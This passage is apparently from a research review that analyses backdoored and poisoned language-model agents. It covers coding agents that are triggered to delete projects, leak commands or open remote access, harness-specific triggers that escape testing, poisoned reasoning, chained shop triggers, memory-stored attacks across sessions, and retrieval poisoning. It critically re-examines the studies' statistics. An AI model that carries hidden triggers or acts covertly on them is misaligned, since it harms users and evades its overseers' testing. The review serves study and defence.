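Syros and colleagues used one copy for each poisoned example, so $c = 1$. At a poison rate of 50%, the training set has about 2,400 ordinary examples, 1,200 poisoned ones and 1,200 copies, so a quarter of it is poisoned. At 25%, about 600 examples are poisoned, or one sixth of the set, and at 10%, about 240 are, or one twelfth. None of these figures is comparable with the rates that Hu and colleagues report for training from scratch.

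Syros and colleagues tested each combination of model, payload and poison rate in two ways. The first used coding tasks that came from the same collection as the training data but that the model had not been trained on. The second used five open-source GitHub projects, with the trigger hidden in a file name or in the contents of a file.

| Model | Payload | Similar tasks, 25% poison | Unfamiliar projects, 25% poison | Similar tasks, 50% poison | Unfamiliar projects, 50% poison |
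|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Delete the project | 95% | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| 4 billion | Leak commands | 92% | 33% | 86% | 95% |
| 4 billion | Remote access | 86% | 44% | 94% | 90% |
| 9 billion | Delete the project | 100% | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| 9 billion | Leak commands | 95% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| 9 billion | Remote access | 97% | 58% | 95% | 89% |

On similar tasks, doubling the poison rate made little difference because the success rate was already high. On unfamiliar projects, it raised the success rate from 33–63% to 84–95%. At poison rates of 10% and below, the backdoor sometimes worked on similar tasks but never on unfamiliar projects. Syros and colleagues tested these low rates only with the payload that leaks commands.

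The gap in success rates between similar and unfamiliar tasks casts doubt on the high rates in the early experiments, most of which used test tasks close to the training data. Yang and colleagues needed only 50 poisoned examples to make a shopping agent prefer Adidas in 78% of cases. In *Kerkoporta*, about 240 examples produced no successes on unfamiliar projects. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but testing only on similar tasks would have made the 25% backdoors seem almost fully learned.

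The minimum amount of poison is harder to determine because the number of clean examples stayed the same throughout, so a higher poison rate always meant both more poisoned examples and a larger share of them. The backdoor may need several hundred poisoned examples regardless of the training set's size, or it may need a certain share. The difference matters to anyone fine-tuning a model on a much larger dataset, where several hundred examples would be a much smaller share.

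Syros and colleagues consider an attacker who assembles the whole training set, chooses the training method and publishes the resulting checkpoint. This attacker can use high poison rates, which someone who can only slip a few examples into another developer's data would struggle to achieve. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses both poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as threats to coding agents. The *Kerkoporta* results are evidence about the threat from poisoned checkpoints.

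When a backdoor failed, it was nearly always because the model read the trigger and did nothing, rather than because it got the payload's syntax wrong. In 11 of the 12 combinations in the table, the model reproduced the payload perfectly whenever it issued it. The exception was the smaller model with the command-leaking payload at 25% poison, which sometimes garbled its calls.

### Five test projects

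In the unfamiliar projects, the user's request never contained the trigger. The agent came across it during ordinary work, such as listing files, reading the project description or searching for comments. Syros and colleagues ran each task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without. The success rates below are the lowest and highest across the two models and three payloads.

| Project | The user's request | Location of the trigger | Success, 25% poison | Success, 50% poison |
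|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | List and explain the files | File name | 10–50% | 37–100% |
| isarray | Summarise the project | File contents | 15–100% | 100% |
| typer | Find and carry out assigned to-do comments | File contents | 60–100% | 100% |
| dotenv | Describe the tests | File name | 13–72% | 77–100% |
| cli-spinners | Report the version and purpose | File contents | 0–30% | 50–100% |

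The averages at 25% poison therefore combine projects where the backdoor nearly always worked with others where it hardly ever did. The trigger's location does not explain the difference, because the agent read the trigger in a file in both isarray and cli-spinners, yet average success at that rate was about 77% in isarray and 12% in cli-spinners. Something else about the project or the request must matter, but Syros and colleagues do not identify it.

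Each average comes from about 100 runs, but runs on the same project tend to have similar results, so the uncertainty is closer to that of a sample of five projects than of 100 independent runs. If the set had included another project like cli-spinners instead of typer, the averages at 25% poison would have been much lower. The rise in the averages from 25% to 50% poison is better supported, because it appears for both models and all three payloads.

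The averages also leave out runs in which the agent never came across the trigger. This happened most often in dotenv, where the smaller model read the trigger in as few as 11 of 20 runs. When every run is counted, the success rates at 50% poison fall from 84–95% to 79–90%. Even these lower rates apply only when the agent is working on a project that contains the trigger.

### Misfires

In the tests without the trigger, 11 of the 12 combinations never produced the payload. The exception was the larger model with the remote-access payload at 50% poison, which produced it in 5 of 20 runs on left-pad and in none on the other projects. Syros and colleagues report this as a false-trigger rate of 5%, the average over the five projects.

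A user who asked this model to list and explain the files in left-pad would set off the payload about one time in four without any trigger, a pattern that a single average hides. The model may have learned to connect the payload partly with lists of files, the kind of error the clean copies were supposed to prevent.

The absence of misfires in 100 clean runs gives the attacker only limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or somewhat higher given how similar the runs on each project were. The clean runs also covered only five short requests, a narrow sample of what developers ask for.

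### Coding ability before and after reinforcement learning

An attacker who wants people to download a checkpoint needs it to be good at coding. Syros and colleagues measured the coding ability of the models with the command-leaking payload at 50% poison, using two standard tests. TerminalBench-Lite consists of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported on GitHub, each with tests that check the fix.

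| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion | After poisoning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9 billion | After poisoning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

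Both models scored 5 to 7 points lower on each test after fine-tuning on the poisoned data. Syros and colleagues attribute the loss to the attack, but they did not train a comparison model on the clean trajectories alone. They also cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, so most of the loss probably comes from fine-tuning itself rather than the backdoor.

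The poisoned models were also slower. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model ran out of time on 92 tasks, up from 46. Syros and colleagues suspect that the models learned to reason at greater length from the much larger model whose solutions they had imitated. Without the runs that timed out, poisoning lowered the larger model's score by only 0.8 points on TerminalBench-Lite and 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

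Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to restore the models' coding performance. The model attempts each coding task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The smaller model regained most of what it had lost on SWE-bench Verified and scored higher than the original model on TerminalBench-Lite. The larger model regained less than a point on TerminalBench-Lite and nothing on SWE-bench Verified.

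Syros and colleagues' claim that this training "recovers most or all" of the loss therefore holds for the larger model only if timeouts are excluded. By that measure, the model scored 57.8 on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with 51.3 for the original, and came within 1.3 points of the original on SWE-bench Verified. But excluding timeouts inflates the average of a model that times out on hard tasks, and for the user a timeout is a failure.

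Syros and colleagues also point out that a backdoored model can outperform the original, which gives people a reason to download it. A user choosing between checkpoints might well make that comparison, but the original model had not had the extra reinforcement learning. When Ivison and colleagues trained a clean 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with reinforcement learning for much longer, its score on TerminalBench-Lite rose from 49.4 to 65.6. They used a different harness, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but an honest developer could probably offer a better model than the attacker's.

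Part of the recovery may come from practice with the test harness rather than from better programming. The poisoned models had learned from trajectories recorded in Claude Code, but both the reinforcement learning and the coding tests used a simpler harness called Terminus-2. Ivison and colleagues found that Terminus-2 works less reliably with small models, because the models have to control the computer through individual keystrokes.

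The backdoor was practically unaffected. Attack success changed from 94.8% to 96.2% and from 84.1% to 83.8%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. As with clean fine-tuning, one likely reason is that the practice tasks did not contain the trigger, so the scoring program had nothing to penalise.

The type of training may also have helped. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under ordinary fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning tends to find a way to do a new task well that is close to the model's existing behaviour. The study covered useful abilities, not backdoors, but a learned response to a trigger could persist for the same reason.

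Syros and colleagues conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. The early experiments with clean fine-tuning support this, but the test by Syros and colleagues was mild. The attacker did the training, aiming to keep the backdoor, and the training lasted at most 22 steps, compared with 500 for Ivison and colleagues. A buyer who retrained the model at length on their own tasks might weaken the backdoor more.

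### Other harnesses

All the poisoned trajectories in the main experiments came from Claude Code. To see whether the backdoor would work in other agents, Syros and colleagues also tested the models in Codex and Pi, an open-source coding agent. They used a poison rate of 50% and the same five projects.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion | 91% | 77% | 63% |

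The backdoor carried over better to Pi than to Codex. Pi's tool for running commands resembles the one in Claude Code, while Codex requires the model to express the same command in a different form. When the model issued the payload, it reproduced it almost perfectly, and it never misfired in these tests. As with the lower poison rate, the failures came mostly from the model not acting on the trigger.

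Success rates again varied widely between projects, which the averages don't show. In typer, the smaller model's success rate fell from 100% in Claude Code to 7% in Codex, while the larger model's stayed at 100%. In cli-spinners, the smaller model never succeeded in either new harness. An attacker could expect some victims on harnesses absent from the training data, but could not predict which combinations of harness and project would work.

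Syros and colleagues then built a version that works in only one harness. It issues the payload only if the agent reads the trigger and the harness offers a tool they chose because it is specific to Claude Code. The list of tools is in the prompt from the start, so this backdoor depends on both what the agent observes and how it is set up. To teach the model to require both the trigger and the tool, they added clean examples with only the trigger and others with only the tool.

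When the tool was available, the attack worked in 63% of runs for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one. When Syros and colleagues removed the tool from Claude Code, or ran the models in Pi, the attack never worked. The extra condition considerably lowered the attack's success rate on the smaller model but did not noticeably affect it on the larger one.

A backdoor of this kind is hard to find by testing. Even someone who tried the exact trigger in Pi would see nothing wrong. The same could happen in a reduced version of Claude Code, which testers have practical reasons to use. Syros and colleagues cut its roughly 40 tools to a small set for their experiments, to keep the agents light and comparable.

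Without the trigger, the larger model still issued the payload in 5% of runs when the tool was available, 1% when it was not, and 2% in Pi.

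## Experiments that corrupt the agent's reasoning

A backdoored agent can take harmful steps and still reach a correct answer. In an early test from 2024, Yang and colleagues trained an agent to send its translation work to one chosen tool. Later experiments tested whether a model's written reasoning controls what it does next, and their results differ. In coding agents, a backdoor trained without reasoning about the trigger failed almost completely on unfamiliar projects. On mathematics questions, researchers diverted most of the reasoning, but few of the answers followed the diverted reasoning.

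### A translation agent with one preferred tool

In a Thought-Attack, training pushes up this product, in the same notation as before:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N-1} \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid q,\ \widehat{ta}_{<i},\ \hat{o}_{<i}) \;\cdot\; \pi_\theta(ta_N \mid q,\ \widehat{ta}_{<N},\ \hat{o}_{<N})$$

The hats again mark the differences from a normal trajectory, which now include the observations. The final step $ta_N$ has no hat, so the model learns to end an altered trajectory with a normal answer.

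Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 4,000 trajectories from ToolBench, a large public collection of tasks that need outside tools. Eighty of these were translation tasks, which any of three tools could do. They varied the target tool's share of the eighty tasks from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, and split the rest equally between the other two tools. The trigger is any request for a translation, so it comes from the user and not from an observation.

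Every translation trajectory in the poisoned data came from the original collection, and the attack changed only the mix of tools. Yang and colleagues advise users to check training trajectories for quality and toxicity, but that check would miss this attack because each example is an ordinary translation with no malicious text. Counting how often each tool appears would work better.

The experiment used 100 translation requests and two measures of success. The stricter measure counts a task only if the agent uses the target tool exclusively, and the looser one counts it if the agent calls that tool at least once. The looser measure is the relevant one for eavesdropping, because the agent has to include the text in its call and whoever runs the tool can copy it immediately. If the agent sends half of a contract to the target tool, receives an error and finishes the job with another tool,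 the stricter measure records a failure even though the attacker has half of the contract.

By both measures, poisoning made the agents more likely to call the target tool. They completed about as many tasks as the clean agent, on translations and on other requests. Yang and colleagues conclude that the final answers stay correct, but their measure counts completed tasks, and they report no comparison of the translations themselves.

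The baseline may exaggerate the effect. The clean agent had no training examples of the target tool, so it had little reason to choose that tool, whereas an agent with no preference would pick each of the three tools about a third of the time. At the 25% setting, the target tool had 20 training examples and the other two had 30 each, so the training still favoured the other tools. It favoured the target only at settings of 50% and above.

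Whether such a preference is harmful depends on who runs the tool. Yang and colleagues suggest the same kind of training could also personalise an agent for its user. The record of tool calls shows which service the agent used, and a company that allows only approved translation tools would prevent the leak without having to find the backdoor.

### Reasoning about the trigger in coding agents

The poisoned examples in *Kerkoporta* contained two added pieces of reasoning. In the first, the model notes the trigger and decides to issue the payload, and in the second, it notes that it has done so. Syros and colleagues removed this reasoning and trained both models again, with the command-leaking payload and a 50% poison rate.

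| Model | Reasoning about the trigger in training | Success, similar tasks | Success, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Yes | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | No | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion | Yes | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | No | 60.9% | 0.0% |

The backdoor almost stopped working on unfamiliar projects. The smaller model's 1.0% success rate would match a single success in about 100 runs. Syros and colleagues call the chain of thought the "primary driver" of the attack.

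The test shows that the reasoning text matters during training. Because the two versions of each model differ in their weights as well as in what they write, the test does not show whether the text a model writes during a task causes its action.

At least two explanations are plausible. The model's written statement that it sees the trigger and will act on it may itself cause the harmful call, because the call is then the natural continuation, even in a project that looks nothing like the training tasks. Alternatively, training the model to name the trigger may have taught it to pick the trigger out of long tool outputs, and the statement may be unnecessary by the time the model acts. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by deleting the statement mid-run and counting how often the payload still appears. Syros and colleagues do not report such a test.

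The larger model carried out the attack in 60.9% of similar tasks even without any training on reasoning about the trigger, which suggests that the reasoning text is not always necessary. Syros and colleagues think the model's greater capacity let it connect the payload with the structure of the poisoned examples. They give no false-trigger rate for this version, so it may have been responding partly to other features of the familiar tasks. They also suggest that larger models might need the reasoning text less, but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

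The same paper compares *Kerkoporta* with BadAgent, the 2024 method of Wang and colleagues, and reports success rates of 1.0% and 0.0% for BadAgent on unfamiliar projects. These match the figures in the table because the set-up is the same. Syros and colleagues applied BadAgent's approach to their own models by leaving out the reasoning about the trigger, so the comparison adds no independent evidence that reasoning matters. It is also weak evidence about the original BadAgent results, which came from older models, different tasks and actions written as plain text.

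Anyone who reads the reasoning can see an attack that depends on such text, as with the driving backdoors of Jiao and colleagues. However, Syros and colleagues cite other work that reports harmful outputs alongside innocent-looking reasoning, so clean reasoning text does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Diverted reasoning with correct answers

Experiments on models without tools give more direct evidence on whether reasoning controls the answer. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a set of poisoned ones. They poisoned only the reasoning in that set and kept the questions and answers correct.

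In the main test, the trigger was the problem itself. The problem in a poisoned example might be to find the last three digits of a factorial. The reasoning starts normally, but then comes a false claim that the problem is equivalent to one about Fibonacci numbers, followed by a solution to that problem instead. The recorded answer is still correct for the factorial. Further examples linked the Fibonacci problem to a third problem and the third to a fourth, in the hope that the model would follow the whole chain.

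Foerster and colleagues counted the model's reasoning as diverted if it ended on a different problem from the one asked, and its answer as diverted if it addressed a different problem. They tested the model on 400 questions with numbers it had not seen in training.

| Poisoned examples for each link | Diverted reasoning | Diverted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 73% |
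| 30 | 24% | 6% | 67% |
| 50 | 58% | 12% | 68% |
| 70 | 64% | 14% | 68% |

At the highest level, the reasoning went wrong more than four times as often as the answer. The longer chains rarely worked. The reasoning followed two links on only 3% of the factorial questions, and three links on none.

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations. Sometimes the model notices that the two problems differ and reasons its way back to the original one, but they found it doing this explicitly in only 17 of 680 traces. More often, the model finishes the wrong calculation and then answers the original question as if the reasoning had not happened. They suspect that it has learned to associate the marker that opens the reasoning with the false logic, and the marker that opens the answer with its normal logic.

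The training may have produced this split. Each poisoned example pairs wrong reasoning with a right answer, which teaches the model that the answer does not depend on the reasoning. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their variations supports it, because the model's answers followed the answers in its training data regardless of its reasoning. When they also poisoned the recorded answers for the last link, 84% of the model's answers for that link were wrong in the intended way. For the other two links, whose recorded answers they had left clean, the figure stayed at about 14%.

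The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to ignore its own reasoning, but not that models usually do. Researchers can also deliberately train this separation between a model's reasoning and its output, as in *Ulterior Motives* (2026). The experiment's results also come from written answers to mathematics questions. An agent often acts immediately after a thought, so a diverted thought might affect a tool call more than an answer.

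An overlapping group of researchers got a very different result from a similar design. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) also changed only the reasoning, in no more than 1% of the training examples. In one test, the altered examples were chemistry problems whose reasoning also promoted a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic. The researchers wanted the trained model to recommend that VPN when someone asked about online privacy, although no training question was about privacy.

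Chaudhari and colleagues report success rates above 70% on such target tasks. Their other goals included making the model repeat a false claim about chemistry and use an unverified software package in its code. The software package goal is the closest to a payload for an agent, because a coding agent might install the package.

The two results are compatible. Foerster and colleagues trained their model on correct answers to the same questions they wanted to corrupt. The chemistry examples had correct answers too, but the training data contained no clean answers about privacy, so no examples counteracted the poisoned ones. A product recommendation also fits easily into a good answer, whereas a Fibonacci number contradicts arithmetic the model has already learned.

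*Thought-Transfer* does not settle whether reasoning causes the answer, though, because the model may have learned to favour the product in its reasoning and answers separately. The behaviour also has no secret trigger, since it appears whenever a user raises the topic, much like the preference for one translation tool.

Training on the poisoned data raised scores on three reasoning tests by 10 to 15%, which Chaudhari and colleagues see as an incentive to adopt the data. The gain probably comes from the good examples that make up 99% of the set. If so, a copy without the poisoned examples would help just as much.

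### Errors that carry through to the answer

In other studies from 2025, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer supported by plausible reasoning. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The triggers were ordinary phrases in the prompt, like those people use to ask for careful reasoning. The test questions covered arithmetic, algebra, formal proofs and common sense.

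The method changes about 0.15% of a model's parameters, in the parts that respond most to a given type of question. A separate check compares each prompt with the trigger phrases to decide whether to switch on the altered parts. An attacker would have to supply the software for this check along with the weights, so the results apply less to an ordinary downloaded checkpoint than those of *Kerkoporta* do.

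Zhao and colleagues measured wrong final answers and corrupted reasoning steps separately. These averaged 91.2% and 84.9%, respectively, in their comparison with other methods. Part of the gap comes from what they call shortcutting, where the model gets every reasoning step right but gives a wrong answer. This happened more often on simple arithmetic than on formal proofs. Shortcutting is the reverse of what Foerster and colleagues saw, but it also suggests that a model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning.

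The success measure counts any wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes. Clean Mistral 7B, one of the models, got about 11% of the questions wrong without any attack. These mistakes most affect the claim that the backdoor carries over to other types of question. A Mistral model with a backdoor for one type got 21 to 33% of triggered questions of other types wrong, compared with 8 to 14% for the clean model, so a good part of the apparent transfer is ordinary error.

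Zhao and colleagues also found more corruption late in the reasoning. In Mistral, it rose from 75.6% at the first step to 91.2% at the fifth. They infer that later steps are more vulnerable, but early errors would produce the same pattern by making the steps that build on them wrong.

The trigger can also appear in the model's own reasoning. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) hides rules in the instructions of customised chatbots, such as those outside developers publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Under one rule, the model changes a number whenever its reasoning includes an addition. The user's question need not contain a plus sign, so a filter on questions and observations would miss the trigger. Jiao and colleagues' household robot similarly reacted when a kitchen appeared in its own plan.

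This attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself has no backdoor by this report's definition. The hidden rule is in the model's instructions, where anyone who can read them can find it.

Guo and colleagues tested five models. They measured attack success only in cases where the hidden rule had already activated, and for arithmetic it averaged 71 to 88%, depending on the set of questions. Some of these figures mean little, because on the hardest mathematics set Llama 3 got 78% of questions wrong with no attack, more than the 50 to 66% they report as attack success for the same model and questions.

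More capable models were more susceptible. When the trigger was a single letter in the reasoning and the payload was to invert the answer, the attack succeeded in 15% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 99% with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. This is probably because o1 is better at following complicated instructions, including harmful ones. The result does not imply that capable models are easier to corrupt through training.

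One of the *DarkMind* tests is closer to an agent's work. A customised version of GPT-4o wrote a program to generate verification codes. When its reasoning mentioned words such as "bank" or "secure", it was meant to use a predictable source of random numbers instead of a safe one. The program still runs and its codes look normal, so a user who only tries it out would probably not notice, but an attacker may be able to predict the next code.

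Other backdoors change how much the model reasons. Chaudhari and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which a trigger makes the model skip its reasoning, and others in which it makes the model reason at excessive length. An agent that reasons too long at every step could still finish the task correctly, but its user would pay for the extra computing.

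## Experiments with several triggers and with stored memory

Most of the backdoors described so far pair one trigger with one payload. Researchers have also trained agents that attack only after seeing several triggers in a fixed order, and agents that save their progress in memory and continue the attack in a later session. In an experiment from December 2026, the model writes the trigger itself. Other studies use the word "backdoor" for attacks that work through an agent's memory or tools and leave the model unchanged.

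### A chain of triggers in a shop

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, trained WebShop agents to ignore the user's request and buy the most expensive item. Suppose a user asks for a cheap desk lamp, and the request contains a meaningless two-letter token. This token is the first trigger, and it makes the agent search for the attacker's product instead of a lamp. The second trigger is the words on the results page that identify this product, which make the agent open the product's page. That page contains the third trigger, which makes the agent buy the product.

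The attacker finds the later triggers by making the purchase once in advance and picking out distinctive words from the pages along the way. In the notation used earlier, the agent takes the $k$-th malicious action only if

$$tr_1 \in q,\quad tr_2 \in o_1,\quad \dots,\quad tr_k \in o_{k-1}$$

where $tr_i$ is the $i$-th trigger. If an expected trigger is missing, the agent takes a "rollback" action and returns to the user's task. To teach this, Qiu and colleagues added training examples in which the chain breaks off, and others in which a later trigger appears without the earlier ones.

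The first trigger is in the request, and only the later ones are in observations. The attacker has to write the request or get the user to include the token. After that, the agent's actions lead it to the remaining triggers, which mainly confirm that it is still on the expected path. The attack therefore depends on the shop's catalogue, and the chain should stop if the shop renames or drops the product.

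Qiu and colleagues tested four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 393 trajectories. The agents took the malicious action in 95 to 100% of cases at each step when all the required triggers were present, and in at most 4% of cases when any were missing.

These rates are for single steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing the whole chain would be the product of the rates, which for Llama 3.1, the weakest of the four, is about $0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 92\%$. Under the same assumption, a chain of ten steps that each worked 95% of the time would succeed in only about 60% of runs.

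When Llama 3.1 had read the first and third triggers but not the second, it returned to normal work in only 57% of cases. It never took the malicious action in this test, so in the remaining cases it must have done something that served neither the attacker nor the user.

In a further test on one model, Qiu and colleagues used the ordinary word "exactly" as the first trigger. The attack always worked and never misfired on incomplete chains. A version with another rare token misfired in 20% of cases where only the third trigger was missing. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rare token gives the sharper boundary. The false-trigger rate for "exactly" also leaves out customers who set off the attack by happening to use the word, so it understates the attacker's risk of accidental activation.

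The results for a model that reads screenshots are inconsistent. One table gives a success rate of 100% at the third step, and another gives 75%. The summary row with the 100% figure is identical to the row for one of the text models, which suggests a copying mistake.

### Missing and wrong pages

Qiu and colleagues also claim that their training makes agents better at ordinary shopping and at coping with faulty pages. They compared the backdoored models with versions trained only on clean trajectories, using tasks that contained no trigger. In one test the first page came back empty, and in another an unrelated page sometimes replaced the correct one.

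| Model | Training | Completed, normal pages | Completed, first page empty | Completed, some wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM | Clean | 56% | 59% | 39% |
| AgentLM | Backdoored | 68% | 61% | 47% |
| AgentEvol | Clean | 78% | 55% | 55% |
| AgentEvol | Backdoored | 80% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Clean | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | Backdoored | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | Clean | 18% | 22% | 8% |
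| Qwen3 | Backdoored | 10% | 10% | 7% |

The claim holds for at most two of the four models. AgentLM and AgentEvol, which other researchers had already trained on WebShop, did better with the backdoor than with clean training. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 did no better in any of the tests and usually did worse.

Even the first two models rarely completed tasks when a wrong page appeared. The backdoored AgentLM completed 1.8% of them (about one run in 56) and the backdoored AgentEvol 8.8% (about five in 57), while the clean versions completed none. Nearly all of AgentLM's gain in this test therefore came from runs in which no wrong page appeared.

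The best evidence for the claim is AgentEvol's result with an empty first page, where the backdoored version was 23 points ahead of the clean one. In the same test, the backdoored AgentLM was only two points ahead of the clean one. When the third page was empty, the backdoored AgentLM completed 3% of tasks and the clean one 7%.

Any gains probably come from the rollback examples, because they give the agent practice in recovering from unexpected pages. Qiu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on rollback examples without the malicious ones, so they have not shown that the backdoor itself helps. An honest developer could probably get the same benefit by adding only the rollback examples.

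### Attacks that continue in later sessions

The shopping attack ends with the purchase. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to continue an attack across sessions. Each session starts a new conversation, but the harness adds the contents of the agent's memory to every new prompt.

In the main example, the agent never has file access and network access in the same session. A trigger in the first session makes it save a note that the attack has begun. In a later session with file access, it copies the target data into memory and updates the note. In a session with network access, it then sends the data to the attacker. When it lacks the tools for the next step, it does only the user's work.

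Dai and colleagues describe this as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device whose output depends on its current state and its input:

$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto \big(\delta(s, \sigma),\ \lambda(s, \sigma)\big)$$

$s$ is the stage recorded in memory, and $\sigma$ is what the agent finds in the current session, such as the available tools. The function $\delta$ gives the next stage, and $\lambda$ gives the action. They trained the model on each rule with separate single-session examples, so no training example contained a complete attack.

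They tested each model on 100 series of five sessions with the trigger and 100 without, and repeated this three times. A series counts as a success only if the agent carries out every stage correctly.

| Model | Complete attack, with trigger | Any attack step, without trigger | Final step, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.7% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
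| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 88.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 94.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |

The attack also worked in OpenClaw, an existing agent program that keeps its memory in a file. Both Qwen models completed it in 85% of series. Without the trigger, the smaller model took at least one attack step in 10% of series. A harder version, in which the agent must discard an outdated record and collect it again, succeeded in 26 to 91% of series, depending on the model.

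When Dai and colleagues replaced the training examples for one rule with harmless ones, the step that depended on that rule failed every time, while the other steps mostly kept working. The model had apparently learned separate rules linked through memory, which is relevant to whether such a sequence of steps counts as an aim.

Dai and colleagues put the trigger in the first request, so they did not test it as an observation trigger. Another language model simulated many of the tool responses. Anyone who reads the memory can find the attack's stage and the stolen data. The researchers recommend checking how stored information affects later actions, but they did not test this defence.

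*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) also spreads an attack over several stages, but a program outside the model keeps count of the triggers.

### Attacks on the parts around the model

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) put seven published attacks into one test framework. They divide an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use, and each attack interferes with one of these. They report that, with GPT models, triggers persisted in 43.58% of the attacks on planning, 77.97% of those on memory and 60.28% of those on tool use.

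The figures are average attack success rates, the share of triggered trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They do not measure how long a trigger stayed in the agent's context or how many later steps it influenced, although the word "persisted" suggests that they do.

The averages cover two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on question answering, coding and driving. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, which adds a malicious reasoning step to the prompt. The tool figure combines two attacks, AdvAgent at 87.7% and DemonAgent at 32.9%.

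The averages also leave out the web browsing task, where no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in more than 9% of trials. Including it would lower the three figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. Memory attacks would still succeed most often against the GPT models, but tool attacks did slightly better than memory attacks against the DeepSeek models. Feng and colleagues report no false-trigger rates.

Feng and colleagues did not alter the model in the GPT tests. Its weights are not public, and they describe every attack as a change to one component of the agent, such as the plan, the retrieved text or a tool's output. They tested BadAgent, which normally requires fine-tuning, only on open models. It succeeded there in 7 to 27% of trials, compared with at least 85% in the original experiments by Wang and colleagues. The description by Feng and colleagues suggests that they left out the fine-tuning,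 which would help explain the low rates.

The GPT results are therefore closer to prompt injection, and are not evidence about backdoors hidden in a model's weights. As with a backdoor, though, the harmful behaviour is supposed to appear only with the trigger. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction between attacks that corrupt an agent's memory while the agent is in use and attacks that poison the model during training.

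### Poisoned memories

The same question arises with *AgentPoison*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), an early attack on agents that look up past tasks. Such an agent chooses its action as

$$a = \mathrm{LLM}\big(q,\ \mathcal{E}_K(q, D)\big)$$

where $D$ is a store of earlier requests with their solutions and $\mathcal{E}_K(q, D)$ is the set of $K$ entries most similar to the new request $q$. The attacker adds a few entries to $D$ that pair a request containing the trigger with a harmful solution. The trigger is a phrase that the attacker has optimised so that the retrieval system finds any request containing it similar to the poisoned entries and unlike normal ones. The agent then imitates the harmful solutions.

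The trigger works mainly on the retrieval system, and the model was not trained on it. The attack isn't quite prompt injection either, because the poisoned entries are bad examples rather than instructions. Matsuoka's term for poisoned memory, "post-release contextual backdoor", fits this case well because the attack stays dormant like a backdoor, but in the agent's memory. The trigger phrase has to be in the user's request, so it is not an observation trigger.

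Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, using GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. On average, the agents retrieved only poisoned entries in 81.2% of triggered requests. When this happened, they took the target action 59.4% of the time. The attack had its intended final effect in 62.6% of all triggered requests. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure.

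The final figure is higher than the product of the first two (81.2% of 59.4% is about 48%), so agents must often have reached the attacker's outcome without taking the target action. With Llama 3 on health records, the agent took the target action in only 8 to 22% of cases where retrieval succeeded, but the attack had its final effect in 66 to 69% of requests. Ordinary mistakes may account for some of these successes, since Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for agents without an attack. The Llama 3 agent handled only 33 to 38% of its tasks correctly when it was not attacked.

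The stated poison rate of under 0.1% is also wrong for the health records agent, which had 2 poisoned entries in a store of about 700, or nearly 0.3%. It is right for the other two agents. The driving agent had 20 poisoned entries among 23,000, and the question answering agent had 4 among 10,000.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write directly into the memory store. Many newer agents choose what to save, and according to *MemPoison* (2026), they often discard a simple poisoned entry or separate its trigger from its payload. An attacker can still get such an agent to save harmful text. The MINJA attack did this using only ordinary requests to the agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, the agent stored the malicious records in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8%.

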